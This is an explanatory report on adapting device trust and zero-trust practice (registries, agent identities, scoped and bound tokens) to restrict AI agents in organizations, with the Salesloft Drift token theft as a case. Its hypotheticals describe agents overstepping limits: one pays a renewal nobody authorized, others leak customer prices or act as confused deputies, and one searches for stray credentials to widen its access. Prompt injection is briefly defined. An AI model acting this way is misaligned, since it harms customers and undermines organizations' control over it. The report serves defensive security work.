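# Device trust policies as a model for restricting AI agents inside organizations

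## How organizations came to check devices, and why agents raise the question again

A device trust policy is an organization's rules for which phones and computers may open its email, files and internal systems. The organization keeps a list of known devices, checks the condition of each one, limits what each can reach, and cuts off any that an employee loses or an attacker infects. Companies and public agencies developed these rules over about two decades, mainly for laptops and smartphones. Many now apply the same methods to AI agents. An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses and carries out actions with limited human supervision. It acts through tools, which are functions that let the model do more than write text, such as searching a mailbox or sending a message.

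### The office network and the personal phone

Under the older arrangement, a computer could access company systems if it was on the company's network. An employee at an office desk could open internal services directly, while one at home or in a café first had to start a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that in effect extends the office network to a distant computer. A firewall separated this network from the internet, and security staff called the boundary the perimeter. Ward and Beyer (2014) pointed out in *BeyondCorp* that an attacker who gets through the perimeter can then move around the internal network with little trouble.

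Google, which developed a new design, says it changed its approach in 2011. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) gives several reasons. More employees worked away from the office, and using a VPN was more of a nuisance on a phone than on a laptop. Some contractors worked in the office but needed only a few of the company's systems. Some company services had moved to outside cloud providers, so they were no longer behind the firewall. Employees also regularly brought infected or vulnerable laptops and phones into the office.

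Many of those phones belonged to the employees themselves. Using personally owned phones and computers for work is known as "bring your own device", or BYOD. Kovacs (2010), in *bring your own device to work is finally here*, wrote that most IT departments either blocked personal devices or allowed them grudgingly, and that bans were usually impossible to enforce. Kovacs had a commercial interest in this argument as an executive at Sybase, which sold software for managing such devices. But the figures in IEEE Spectrum's *The Bring-Your-Own-Device Dilemma* are consistent with this account. Forrester Research surveyed almost 10,000 people in 17 countries and found that more than half of information workers owned the devices they worked on. In a survey by the security firm Kaspersky Lab, one in three organizations gave personal phones unrestricted access to company resources, and one in five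 admitted losing business data after a personal device was lost or stolen. Many early iPhone owners were executives, which made it harder for IT departments to keep personal devices out.

Organizations responded with device management, which is software for registering, configuring, checking and wiping devices. *Guidelines for Managing the Security of Mobile Devices in the Enterprise* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that phones needed it because manufacturers aim them at consumers and do not set them up for business use, and because people carry them outside the organization's network. Device management moved control from the building to the device. Two of its terms recur below. Device posture is the measured security condition of a device, such as its system version, disk encryption and installed software. A compliance policy is the list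 of posture requirements that a device must meet.

Not all employees welcomed this. IEEE Spectrum reported that when the state of Michigan prepared a trial BYOD program, users worried most that a remote wipe would destroy their family photos. One compromise was the container, an isolated area of the phone that holds company data and leaves the owner's own programs alone.

### From the network to the single request

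Device management let an organization see which devices were in good order, but it did not by itself stop the office network from giving access to any device connected to it. Google's BeyondCorp program, which the company described in a series of papers from 2014, ended that automatic access. Google put its internal applications on the open internet and made access depend on the person and the device. Tishbi and colleagues reduce the design to three principles: the network someone connects from does not determine what they can reach, access depends on what the company knows about the user and the device, and the system authenticates, authorizes and encrypts every request, not only the first. Google took several years to put most of the basics in place.

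This approach is generally called zero trust. It checks each request against identity, condition and policy, and does not trust any request because of its network location. The idea is older than Google's version. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a NIST publication, traces it through the Jericho Forum, a group that publicized the limits of perimeter defense in 2004, to John Kindervag, who coined the term while at the research firm Forrester. The paper gave the field a common definition and a set of tenets that did not depend on any one company's products. It also explains the reasoning by comparison with an airport, where passengers who have cleared the security checkpoint wait near the gates and all count as trusted. Zero trust tries to make that waiting area as small as possible by moving the checkpoint close to each thing worth protecting.

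Two more terms come from this approach. Least privilege means giving a user, device or program only the access its task needs. Conditional access means granting or refusing access according to who is asking, what device they are using, what they want to access and how risky the request is. Rose and colleagues count applications and other non-human entities among the "subjects" whose requests an organization should check, so the framework already covers software that asks for access, at least in principle.

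### The path of a device's request

Suppose a salesperson uses a laptop to request a customer's record. The company registered that laptop in an inventory long before. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) calls an inventory the main precondition for the system, and Google's drew on more than 15 data sources to keep its record of each machine current. The laptop also needs a credential to prove that it is the machine in the inventory. Google used a digital certificate installed on the device. If the same certificate turned up on a second machine, the system detected the mismatch and lowered its trust in both records. The salesperson also signs in, and the program on the laptop typically receives an access token, a digital credential that it presents to a service to gain access and that usually expires after a set time.

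Google then checks the device's health to help decide what it can access. For a high level of trust, it might require disk encryption, the latest security patches and working management software. Osborn and colleagues describe ranked tiers of trust. Each resource has a minimum tier, and a device below that tier cannot access it. They give the example of a catering company whose delivery crew needs the address of a wedding but not access to the billing system. A laptop that lacks a minor patch might lose access to some applications, while one with a reported infection might reach only the services that repair it.

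Even after the salesperson's laptop passes the check, segmentation limits what it can reach. Segmentation means dividing a network or system so that a compromised part cannot freely reach the rest. The company also has to protect the customer record once it is on the laptop, for instance by encrypting it or keeping it in a container. Finally, if the salesperson reports the laptop stolen, the company withdraws all of its access and, if possible, wipes it.

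### An agent in place of the laptop

Suppose the company now gives part of the job to a sales agent, which reads the sales team's shared mailbox, looks up each sender in the customer database and replies. The agent's model only produces text. Software called the harness gives the model its instructions, tools and working environment. The harness passes each incoming email to the model and carries out the action the model chooses, using the mailbox or the database. If the harness runs on an employee's computer, the agent is called a local agent, even when the model runs on a provider's machines.

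The sales agent also needs access to the company's systems, which the company usually provides in one of two ways. It can create an agent identity, an account that belongs to the agent and is separate from any employee's. Or it can use delegated access, in which the agent acts with permissions that a particular user has passed to it. With an agent identity, the customer database records a lookup by the sales agent, whereas with delegated access it records a lookup on behalf of, say, the regional manager. The agent may then be able to see whatever the manager has allowed it to see.

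The company can register the sales agent, give it a credential, limit what it can reach and shut it off, much as it can with a laptop. The two differ more in who decides what to do. A phone or laptop mostly does what its owner tells it to. Malicious software can make it act by itself, but that is a fault, which health checks are meant to find. The sales agent is designed to act without a person at the keyboard.

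A conventional program also acts without a person at the keyboard. An auto-reply program might send a fixed paragraph in response to any email with "invoice" in the subject line, and its developer could list in advance every message it will send. Nobody can do that for the sales agent. If a customer asks for a discount, the agent might offer one, refuse, or search other customers' records for a comparable price and quote it in the reply. Quoting that price would leak another customer's information, even though the agent used only access that the company gave it.

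OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a similar case involving invoices. An employee who finds that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse recognizes that renewing it is a new commitment and asks someone. A conventional program stops because renewals are outside its rules. An agent may infer that renewing the subscription would help it finish its invoices, and try to pay. The vendor and the amount might both be within its limits, but nobody authorized it to enter a contract. Unlike an ordinary auto-reply program, an agent is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which it wrongly treats text placed in material it reads as instructions, and anyone can send such text to a sales mailbox.

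### Does the comparison with personal phones hold?

Employees can now bring their own agents to work, much as they once brought iPhones. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced Dots, personal agents that keep working after the user has left. According to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026), each has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and answers messages through the workplace chat services Slack and Microsoft Teams. On December 2, OpenAI opened them to a cheaper subscription tier (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

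Standards bodies had begun working on the problem before that. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote that paper, then drew on the public comments for a NIST post, *Back to the Future*, which says that many of the troubles with agents "are not new". People give an agent their own passwords, or credentials that last for months and allow far more access than the task requires. They run it on their own computer under their own account, so the records don't show which of them acted. They also rely on a human to approve each step until the human clicks "allow" without reading. Identity specialists have worked against each of these habits for years, and Fisher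 and Galluzzo want organizations to build on the standards that resulted.

In *Blocking shadow agents won't work. Here's a more secure way forward*, Chuvakin and Kaganovich (2025) of Google Cloud's security office compare unapproved "shadow agents" to BYOD. They describe agents as the latest in a series that began with personal phones and continued with unapproved software and consumer chatbots, and they expect bans to fail again. In one of their invented scenarios, which is close to the sales agent, a sales director connects a public email agent to all his accounts. The agent mistakes a client's confidential restructuring plans for a message from a new customer and puts details from them into a welcome email. They wrote that the threat had not yet materialized, so their case rests on the earlier history rather than on agent incidents.

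Enrique Dans, who teaches innovation at IE Business School, calls the comparison with BYOD "misleading" in *Understanding BYOAI*. He argues that an employee's agent decides, infers and learns, and that it may absorb what the organization knows and leave with the employee. Even so, he expects companies to build closed computing areas in which a personal agent can run under agreed limits, much as BYOD ended with company data in containers.

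The investor Tomasz Tunguz compares personal agents to BYOD in about 2009, but notes that a rogue agent, unlike a rogue phone, can sign contracts. He believes the company will be responsible for what the agent signs. ClawBeat's *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), a summary of an article in The Hacker News, objects that personal agents act as the employee and give IT staff no obvious place to register or manage them.

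These writers are comparing different things. Chuvakin and Kaganovich mostly discuss how employees behave when a useful tool arrives before the company has approved it, and the history of phones is a fair guide to that behavior. Dans and Tunguz discuss the tool itself, so a reader can agree with both pairs. The harder disagreement is over how much of the danger an organization removes by controlling access. NIST's Fisher and Galluzzo expect solutions to grow out of established identity practice, though they also warn that an agent with strictly limited permissions may search for stray credentials to widen them. Tunguz thinks the trouble starts with access that the company meant to give. A sales agent with a registered identity, a short-lived credential and access only to its mailbox and customer records can still promise a customer a price that the company never agreed to.

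## Registering devices and agents

A company has to add a device to its list, a step IT staff call enrollment, before it can apply other controls, such as checking the device's encryption or cutting off its access. Companies now keep lists of agents too. One Microsoft product for this passed 50 million entries about six months after its launch.

### How a device gets onto the list

A company laptop's enrollment can begin before the employee opens the box. Apple, Google and Microsoft each run a service where a reseller can enter the serial numbers of machines a company has bought. When the laptop first goes online, it contacts this service and receives the address of the company's management server. The owner of a personal phone starts enrollment by installing a management app or opening an enrollment page and accepting the terms. In both cases, the server creates a record that typically includes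 the device's model, its system version and whether the company or the employee owns it.

The salesperson then signs in with a work account, which ties the record to a person. Most companies also ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Without it, an attacker with only a stolen password could enroll their own machine as a trusted device.

Next, the server installs a management profile, a set of rules that the operating system enforces. The profile may require a passcode, turn on disk encryption and let the company lock or wipe the device. On a personal phone, it usually applies only to a separate work area.

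The laptop also gets its certificate at this stage. It generates a public key and a matching private key, and keeps the private key, ideally in a chip that never releases it. The company's certificate service signs the public key to create the certificate. At each sign-in, the laptop can use the private key to answer a new challenge, which a thief who has only the password cannot do.

Registration protects little until the company refuses unregistered devices. If the salesperson tries to open work email on an unregistered tablet, the sign-in service finds no valid certificate and shows instructions for enrolling. A company that skips this step, or exempts some applications from it, can list its managed devices but does not know how many others are being used to read the same email.

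### Evidence on unregistered devices

In a ransomware attack, attackers encrypt an organization's files and demand payment. In its 2024 Digital Defense Report, Microsoft found that over 90% of the attacks that reached the ransom stage had used an unmanaged device, either to get in or to encrypt files on other machines remotely. The figure covers only attacks that Microsoft could see through its own products, customers and investigators.

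That percentage describes only attacks that succeeded. Over the same two years, attacks reaching the encryption stage fell threefold, which Microsoft credits to software that interrupts attacks automatically. If such software mostly runs on managed machines, successful attacks will disproportionately involve unmanaged ones. That supports managing devices, but it does not mean that an unmanaged laptop has a 90% chance of causing a disaster. The unmanaged category is also broad and can include forgotten servers as well as employees' home computers. Microsoft also sells device management, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

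Verizon's analysts examined logs from infostealers for the *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025). Infostealers are malicious programs that copy saved logins and system details from an infected computer for criminals to sell. The analysts selected logs that contained a login for a known business application, a usable record of the operating system and at least one email address that was not from a free provider. They classed 46% of the computers these logs came from as non-managed.

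The analysts inferred whether each computer was managed from its edition of Windows. Companies can also manage computers that run the cheaper Pro edition, so the method probably counts some managed machines as unmanaged. The analysts also did not know whether the employers had a BYOD policy or whether people "just logged in with whatever computer they had available". Verizon's *2025 DBIR Executive Summary* (2025) less cautiously attributes the machines mostly to BYOD programs or to company computers used against the rules.

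By the same measure, the other 54% of infostealer-infected computers with company logins were managed. Enrollment makes a computer visible to its company, which may then notice an infection sooner, but it does not keep malware out. Verizon also compared the logs with the names of victims that ransomware groups had published, and found the internet domains of 54% of those victims in the logs or in criminals' sales listings. Stolen logins may have given the attackers access in those cases, but the overlap alone does not prove it.

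Both companies' figures are consistent with attackers often getting in through unregistered machines. Neither figure is enough to calculate how much enrollment reduces the risk, because that requires the breach rates per managed device and per unmanaged device.

### What an agent's record holds

A useful record for the sales agent would include its purpose, the person responsible for it, its tools and the data it can access. People have to supply the first two, but software can collect much of the rest.

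Microsoft's product for this is Agent 365. Its registry shows what each agent is, where it was built, who owns it and which tools it uses, according to Microsoft's (2026) update for its November Ignite conference. For agents on some platforms, it also shows what users asked for, which models, tools or other agents the agent called, and whether it succeeded. In its launch announcement, *Choose an ecosystem partner for agent security and governance*, Microsoft promised to add a map that links each agent on employees' computers to the accounts it uses and the cloud resources those accounts can reach. Such a map can show access that contradicts the agent's description in the record. For example, the sales agent's stated purpose might mention only the mailbox and the customer database, while its account can also open the finance team's folders because somebody once added it to the wrong group.

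### Blueprints, identities and user accounts

A registry entry describes an agent, but the agent also needs an account that other systems recognize. Many companies keep their employees' work accounts in Microsoft Entra, which has a branch for agents called Entra Agent ID. Microsoft's *Key concepts* advises against giving an agent an ordinary employee account, because sign-in rules written for people do not apply correctly to agents, and automatic reviews of employees' access may remove an agent's access by mistake. Microsoft also advises against using a service principal, an older kind of account for programs, which does not require a named person to be responsible for it.

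Suppose the company has five regional sales teams and each wants its own copy of the sales agent. In Entra, a developer creates an agent identity blueprint, a template for all five, then uses it to create five agent identities, one for each region. According to Microsoft's *Agent ID design patterns*, each agent identity has its own permissions, so the northern agent can have access to only the northern mailbox. A rule the company attaches to the blueprint applies to all five agents.

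Some systems accept only users. If the northern agent needs a mailbox and calendar, or a place in a Teams channel, the company can add an agent's user account, which works much like an employee's. According to Microsoft's *Agent users*, Entra never creates one automatically. Each agent identity can have at most one, and nobody can later move it to a different agent. The restriction makes sense because someone could otherwise easily give a mailbox full of customer correspondence to an agent that the company had approved for something else.

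Entra also divides responsibility for the agent among people. An owner handles technical matters such as configuration. A sponsor is accountable for the agent on the business side and decides whether to keep it, but doesn't need permission to change its settings. An agent with a user account can also have a manager, as an employee does. In the example, the developer would be the owner and the head of sales the sponsor. In a summary of its 2026 Digital Defense Report, Microsoft (2026) treats a named human sponsor and an identity separate from any employee's as requirements for every agent.

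Each of the five laptops has its own private key, but the five sales agents' identities have no credentials. Instead, the blueprint uses credentials that only it holds to obtain access tokens for all of them. *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) describes an independent test by the security firm Compass Security, in which the tester tried to add credentials directly to an agent identity and could not. Central credentials are easier to manage and leave fewer keys to steal. But a thief who obtains the blueprint's key could request access as any of the five sales agents, whereas a thief who extracts a laptop's key can impersonate only that laptop.

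### What 50 million registered agents means

Agent 365 went on general sale in May 2026. At launch it covered Microsoft's ready-made agents in its Copilot and Teams products, agents that customers had built with Microsoft's tools, and agents from partners such as the customer-service company Zendesk. A preview feature also imported agents from Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. By November, administrators could connect other platforms, including those of Salesforce and Databricks. Once an administrator connects a platform, Agent 365 adds all its agents to the registry without changes to their code. On November 17, Microsoft announced that organizations had registered more than 50 million agents.

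Some of the 50 million entries may reflect someone's decision to admit an agent, but when a company connects a platform, the agents already on it are registered together, without requiring anyone to review them first. Microsoft charges per person rather than per agent, so the license gives companies no added reason to prune the list.

The count is good evidence that companies have a great many agents and that automatic collection can find them, but it shows little about how well companies control them. It does not separate agents in daily use from abandoned experiments, or agents whose sponsors oversee them from agents whose sponsors are only names in the registry. It also omits agents on platforms that nobody connected to the registry, which are the ones a security team would most like to know about.

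Listing an agent did not always let the company stop it, either. In May, the link to Amazon's and Google's platforms let companies find and inventory agents there, and Microsoft said the ability to start, stop and delete them would come "soon". In November, Microsoft was still extending Entra identities, which let a company revoke an agent's access, to agents on outside platforms, and it expected to finish in December. Microsoft wrote that the growth in agents raises the question of who owns each one and what risk it carries.

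An agent may also be registered after it has started work. A strict company blocks a laptop until somebody has enrolled it, but an agent that Agent 365 copies from another platform may already have been in use for months. The registry can restrict agents as enrollment restricts devices only if the mailbox and the customer database block agents that lack a registered identity.

Microsoft also offers something closer to real device enrollment. Windows 365 for Agents, which opened as a US-only preview in May, gives an agent a Windows computer in the cloud. Customers manage that computer with Intune, which many companies use for employees' laptops, so it appears on the company's device list. The company still has to register the agent itself, because the same managed computer could run either a careful or a careless sales agent.

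### Short lives, many copies and absent owners

An agent may exist for only a minute, whereas a company keeps a laptop for years. To answer a complicated request for a quote, the sales agent might start one helper agent to search old contracts and another to check stock, then shut both down. A registry that collects its entries at intervals could miss them. If the helpers work under the sales agent's identity, the registry stays short, but the customer database cannot identify which of them made a lookup. Giving each helper its own identity makes the lookups traceable but soon leaves the company with thousands of dead accounts.

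Entra has an automatic cleanup for this second problem. According to Microsoft's documentation, deleting an agent identity also removes whatever depends on it, with a soft-delete stage in case of mistakes. An administrator or a program still has to delete the identity first. For helpers that run for only seconds, it seems more practical to register the parent agent and have its harness log what each helper did.

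Copies of an agent can diverge. The five regional sales agents begin alike, but the southern team may add a tool for issuing refunds, and the blueprint's description no longer fits that team's agent. The company also cannot count copies as it counts laptops. Google's BeyondCorp system treated one certificate on two machines as a warning sign. But software often runs as several copies under a single account when there is a lot of work, so an administrator learns almost nothing about an agent from seeing its credentials in two places.

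When a salesperson resigns, somebody asks for the laptop back, and if nobody does, the next stocktake shows that it is missing. An agent with its own identity can keep answering customers after the person who understood its instructions has left. Microsoft calls such agents orphaned. Entra now has templates that notify a sponsor's manager and any cosponsors, and that transfer sponsorship automatically when the sponsor leaves or changes roles. This keeps a sponsor on record, but the new sponsor may not know what the agent does or have any interest in it. A company would do well to make the new sponsor confirm within a few weeks that the agent should keep running.

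### Personal agents and the consent click

Unlike these agents, a personal agent in the cloud may not run on a platform that the company could connect to its registry. OpenAI's Dots, which run on its own computers, are now available worldwide to subscribers of several personal and small-business plans. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* adds that they are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations. Forlini describes Dots as a competitor to Meta's Muse.

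Many personal agents will never touch an employer's data, but Verizon's figures on workplace AI give some idea of how often people use personal accounts for work. In its 2025 data, 15% of employees regularly used generative AI services on company devices. By 2026 the share had tripled to 45%. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) describes the whole 45% as unapproved use, while TechRadar's *Forget stolen passwords* (2026) describes it as all use of AI tools at work, with 67% of those users going through personal accounts. TechRadar's reading fits the 2025 figure better, since the 15% included both approved and unapproved use. On that reading, about 30% of employees use a personal AI account for work. Most of them probably use chatbots, but people can now also get a Dot through an OpenAI chatbot account.

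Suppose the northern region's manager pays for a Dot and wants it to watch the sales mailbox. When the manager chooses "connect" in the Dot's settings, the sign-in page for the company's email service opens and lists the permissions the app requests, such as reading mail and sending it in the manager's name. The manager clicks "accept", and the email service issues an access token to OpenAI. From then on, customers' messages travel from the email provider's data center to OpenAI's. The manager's laptop is still enrolled, encrypted and up to date, but it is no longer involved. Software that looks for agents on employees' computers will not find this one, because the manager installed nothing.

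The click adds an entry for the app to the company's directory, with the permissions and the name of the person who granted them, and an administrator can withdraw the grant. But the entry only describes an app from OpenAI, and does not show that the manager has told a Dot to offer loyal customers 10% off.

The closest remedy is to take the decision away from the manager. Microsoft's and Google's business services both let administrators control which outside apps employees may connect. At the strictest setting, employees cannot approve any apps. When the manager clicks "connect", a request form appears, and an administrator reviews the publisher, the permissions and the manager's reason before allowing or refusing the app. A milder setting in Microsoft's service lets employees approve apps from verified publishers if the permissions are minor, such as seeing the user's name, but requires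 an administrator to decide on any app that reads mail. Under either setting, as with device enrollment, the agent gets nothing until the company has agreed. Both settings apply to the account, so they work even though the agent never touches a company device.

Consent control is coarse, though, because an administrator approves an app, and one app can serve many purposes. If a company lets ChatGPT read mail so that employees can search their inboxes from a chat window, the same approval may also let a Dot work on the mailbox all night. Permissions that employees granted before the rule changed can stay in force until someone reviews them. The company also controls consent only in services that it administers. If the sales team signed up for a scheduling tool without telling IT, the sales team still decides which agents to connect to it.

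A Dot can also get into a website without the consent step. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that Dots can now sign in with logins stored in a password manager. To the website, this looks like the Dot's human manager signing in from an unfamiliar computer. The old device rule is more useful here than the consent setting, because a company that admits only enrolled devices would block a cloud computer that lacks the company's certificate. Neither control applies on a supplier's website, where the company can't set the sign-in rules.

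*OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Dots will also soon have their own email addresses, so that users can copy them in on conversations. A salesperson could then add a personal agent to a customer thread as they would a colleague, without enrolling a device, granting an app consent or signing in. The company's systems would treat the Dot as another outside recipient, so only rules about outgoing mail could stop the message.

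## Credentials and delegated authority

A device or agent on the company's list still has to prove its identity each time it requests access. A laptop can do this with a secret key that never leaves it, but many agents rely on a credential that works for anyone who copies it. In August 2025, attackers used copied credentials of this kind to take data from companies that had connected a sales chatbot to their customer records.

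### How a laptop proves which laptop it is

Most business laptops contain a security component, such as the Trusted Platform Module in Windows machines or the Secure Enclave in Apple's. It holds the private key that the laptop created during enrollment. Before issuing the certificate, the company's certificate service can request evidence, backed by a key that the manufacturer built in, that the private key is stored in hardware and not in a file.

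The challenge at each sign-in is a random number that the server has never used before. The chip signs the number with the private key, and the laptop returns the signature with its certificate. The server checks that the company issued the certificate and has not revoked it, then uses the public key to confirm that the matching private key produced the signature.

A password is weaker because the salesperson has to enter it at every sign-in, and a fake sign-in page can collect it. The laptop sends only a signature on one number, and that signature is useless at the next sign-in.

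Malware on the laptop cannot extract the key, but it can make the chip sign things for as long as it stays there. It is often easier for an attacker to steal the access token or browser cookie that the server issues after sign-in to avoid repeating the whole check at every click. Most of these are bearer credentials, which a service accepts from whoever presents them. An infostealer can copy one from the browser, and the attacker can then continue the salesperson's session on another machine until it expires.

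Agents are more exposed to this kind of theft. Someone signs in once to set up the sales agent, which then uses tokens day and night. Its harness may also run in a data center and move between machines, so no chip belongs to it alone.

### Three ways to give the sales agent access

Suppose the northern sales agent opens the record of a customer, Harlow, at 2 a.m. and quotes Harlow's price to one of Harlow's competitors. The way the company gave the agent access determines what it can learn about the incident in the morning.

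| How the agent gets access | What the customer database logs | Who can answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| It uses the regional manager's login | The manager opened Harlow's record | The manager, who was asleep |
| It has delegated access from the manager | The manager opened Harlow's record through the sales agent | The manager who granted the access, and the agent's owner |
| It has its own agent identity | The northern sales agent opened Harlow's record | The agent's sponsor and owner |

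The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it use the manager's login. The manager types a password into the agent's settings, or runs a local agent under their own computer account. If the agent then opens a record, the manager can truthfully deny having opened it, but the log doesn't show which of them did. The company also can't change the password to stop the agent without locking out the manager. NIST considers shared credentials a particular problem in finance and health care, where an organization may have to prove who carried out a transaction. An agent might also ask the manager for the password. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools, lets an agent ask its user questions during a task, but warns against using this feature for sensitive information.

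With delegated access, the manager keeps the password, and the company can withdraw the agent's permission without changing the manager's own. The agent may still inherit far more access than it needs, since a regional manager can probably see commission rates and staff reviews as well as customer records. Some services also log the user but not the application, which makes delegated access look the same as a borrowed login.

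An agent identity suits a shared mailbox better, because no particular employee is directing the work at 2 a.m. But it can give employees access they do not otherwise have. A junior salesperson who is allowed to see only a few accounts could ask the northern agent for Harlow's record, and the agent, which can read every account in the region, might supply it. Security specialists call a program used in this way a confused deputy. Booth and colleagues raise but leave open the related question of how to tell whether a user may see an answer that an agent has put together from several sources.

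The most useful log therefore records both the agent and the person it is working for. NIST recommends giving agents their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, and tying these to the user or system that operates them. OpenAI also proposes linking log entries so that they connect whoever started the work to the agent, the task, the action and its result. In the example, the company could use these entries to trace the lookup to the competitor's email that prompted it. The company could also learn whom to ask, but not whether to blame the sponsor who accepted the risk or the developer who let the agent read every customer's prices.

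### Limiting what a stolen credential can do

The quickest way to connect an agent to a service is often an API key, a fixed string that a program sends with each request in place of a password. NIST warns that such a key does not prove identity, because any person or program that has it can use it. The key usually gives access to the whole service, and developers often leave it unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. NIST traces many serious breaches to long-lived credentials of this kind and argues that the standards to replace them already exist.

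The basic standard for delegating access is OAuth 2.0, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main standards body for internet protocols, finished in 2012. Consent clicks like the one that connected the manager's Dot to the mailbox usually rely on it, so the agent never receives the password. Instead, the agent gets a token that carries the permissions shown on the consent page, which are called scopes. A token with only the reading scope can't be used to send a reply, no matter who holds it.

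Scopes are often broad, however, and permission to read customer records usually covers all of them. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which the IETF published in 2023, lets a program request narrower permission, such as permission to read only Harlow's record. It helps only where the database's developers have built support for it.

Token exchange, a standard since 2020, lets an agent use several services without giving them all the same token. Without it, the harness might pass the manager's original token to the mailbox, the customer database and a stock-checking tool, and a dishonest or hacked tool could use that token everywhere else. With it, the harness presents the original token to the company's sign-in service and receives a separate one for each destination. The new token can name the manager as the person the agent is acting for and the sales agent as the one acting,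 so the database can log both. OpenAI suggests starting with a token that represents a single task, then exchanging it for narrower credentials as the work proceeds. The standard allows the sign-in service to issue a narrower token but does not require it to.

Each of these tokens can also carry an expiry time and an audience, which is the service that should accept it. If a thief steals a ten-minute token for the stock tool, the customer database will reject it, provided the database checks the audience. Both features are part of finished standards. Their weak point is the refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that lets a program obtain new access tokens without involving the user. An attacker who also steals the refresh token may be able to keep renewing access after the first token expires.

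### Tying a credential to one program

All of the tokens described so far can be bearer tokens. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) gives them something like the protection of the laptop's certificate. The harness generates a key pair, and the sign-in service puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With every request, the harness signs a short statement containing the address it is calling, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token. The customer database checks the signature against the key whose fingerprint is in the token. Someone who copies only the token cannot produce this signature, and a copied statement cannot be used for a different request.

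The IETF finished DPoP in 2023. It protects against the use of tokens stolen from a log or a database, but it helps little if the attacker controls the harness or the developer stored the private key next to the token.

The harness also has to prove its identity before it receives its first token. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) lets it do so without a stored secret, such as a password, that could be stolen. Booth and colleagues describe SPIFFE as a way to issue cryptographic identities to workloads (running programs), and SPIRE as software that implements it.

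In a typical setup, a SPIRE component on the same machine queries the operating system or cloud platform to identify the program making the request, the account it runs under and the software package it started from. If these details match an entry that an administrator created for the northern sales agent, the program receives a certificate that may last only an hour. SPIRE replaces the certificate automatically while the program is running.

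SPIFFE is a specification from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry group, rather than an IETF standard. Companies used it for ordinary server software before they had agents. Its certificate uses the same format as a laptop's. The certificate shows that the right program is running in the right place, but not that the sponsor approved the program's current instructions, because an employee can often change an agent's instructions without changing the software that runs it.

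### Drafts for applications and chains of agents

The finished standards work well enough for one agent that calls a few services inside one company. They are less complete when authority must pass between different vendors' applications, or from the sales agent to a helper it starts.

The draft Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant covers the first case. For example, a salesperson signs in to an agent application through the company's sign-in service. The application asks that service for a signed statement that it may act for the salesperson in the customer database, then exchanges the statement with the database's vendor for an access token. The sign-in service decides according to a policy the company set in advance, so the salesperson sees no consent page. The draft would not cover a personal agent that an employee signed up for separately, because that agent's vendor has no connection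 to the company's sign-in service.

Another draft, Transaction Tokens, covers requests that pass through a chain of programs. When Harlow's email arrives, a token service would create a short-lived token that records who or what started the work and why. The sales agent would pass the token to its contract-searching helper, which would pass it to the archive. Each service could check the original request, so the helper could not use a question about one contract to read all of them. Related work on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) aims to let programs on different platforms verify each other's identity.

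In August 2026, NIST still described WIMSE and the identity assertion grant as emerging, and presented Transaction Tokens as ongoing work on a problem. OAuth is also under revision. MCP follows OAuth 2.1, which was a draft when Booth and colleagues wrote in February. An IETF draft on agent authentication has even less standing because, as OpenAI points out, it is an individual proposal and not an IETF standard.

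In comments to NIST, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains several sign-in standards, attributed the problem partly to existing systems. Agents and their users expect detailed permissions, but the systems that would have to provide them are still maturing. A company that adopts every draft standard will gain little if its customer database offers only "read" and "write" permissions.

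### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift was a chatbot from Salesloft that businesses put on their websites to talk to visitors and turn the conversations into sales leads. Many businesses connected it to Salesforce, a widely used customer database. Drift's job was similar to the sales agent's. Customers gave Drift access to their systems by granting it OAuth tokens, which Salesloft stored.

Intruders were in Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole those tokens, according to the law firm McDermott's alert *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, which cites Salesloft's confirmation. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which reports an investigation by Google's security analysts, dates the thefts from Salesforce customers to between August 8 and at least August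 18. The attackers presented valid tokens, which Salesforce accepted as coming from Drift, and did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce.

The attackers first counted the customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a company's database, then exported the contents. One query collected employees' names, email addresses and phone numbers, and another requested up to 10,000 support cases at a time. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the main aim was to get more credentials, because the attackers searched the stolen text for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for the data-storage company Snowflake. The attackers deleted records of their export jobs, but this did not affect the logs.

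CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* reports that up to 700 Salesloft customers were affected. Google's report gives no total, and it is unclear whether all 700 lost data or some were companies where the attackers tried and failed. The number at risk may have been larger, because Salesloft had more than 5,000 customers across all its products and the attackers had also stolen tokens for hundreds of other services, including Slack, Microsoft's cloud and OpenAI, as Krebs on Security (2025) reported. The only access Google confirmed outside Salesforce was to a very small number of Google Workspace email accounts, on August 9.

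Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was one of the victims. The attackers copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users. Those cases held customers' contact details and whatever customers had pasted into their messages. Cloudflare searched the same data and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse.

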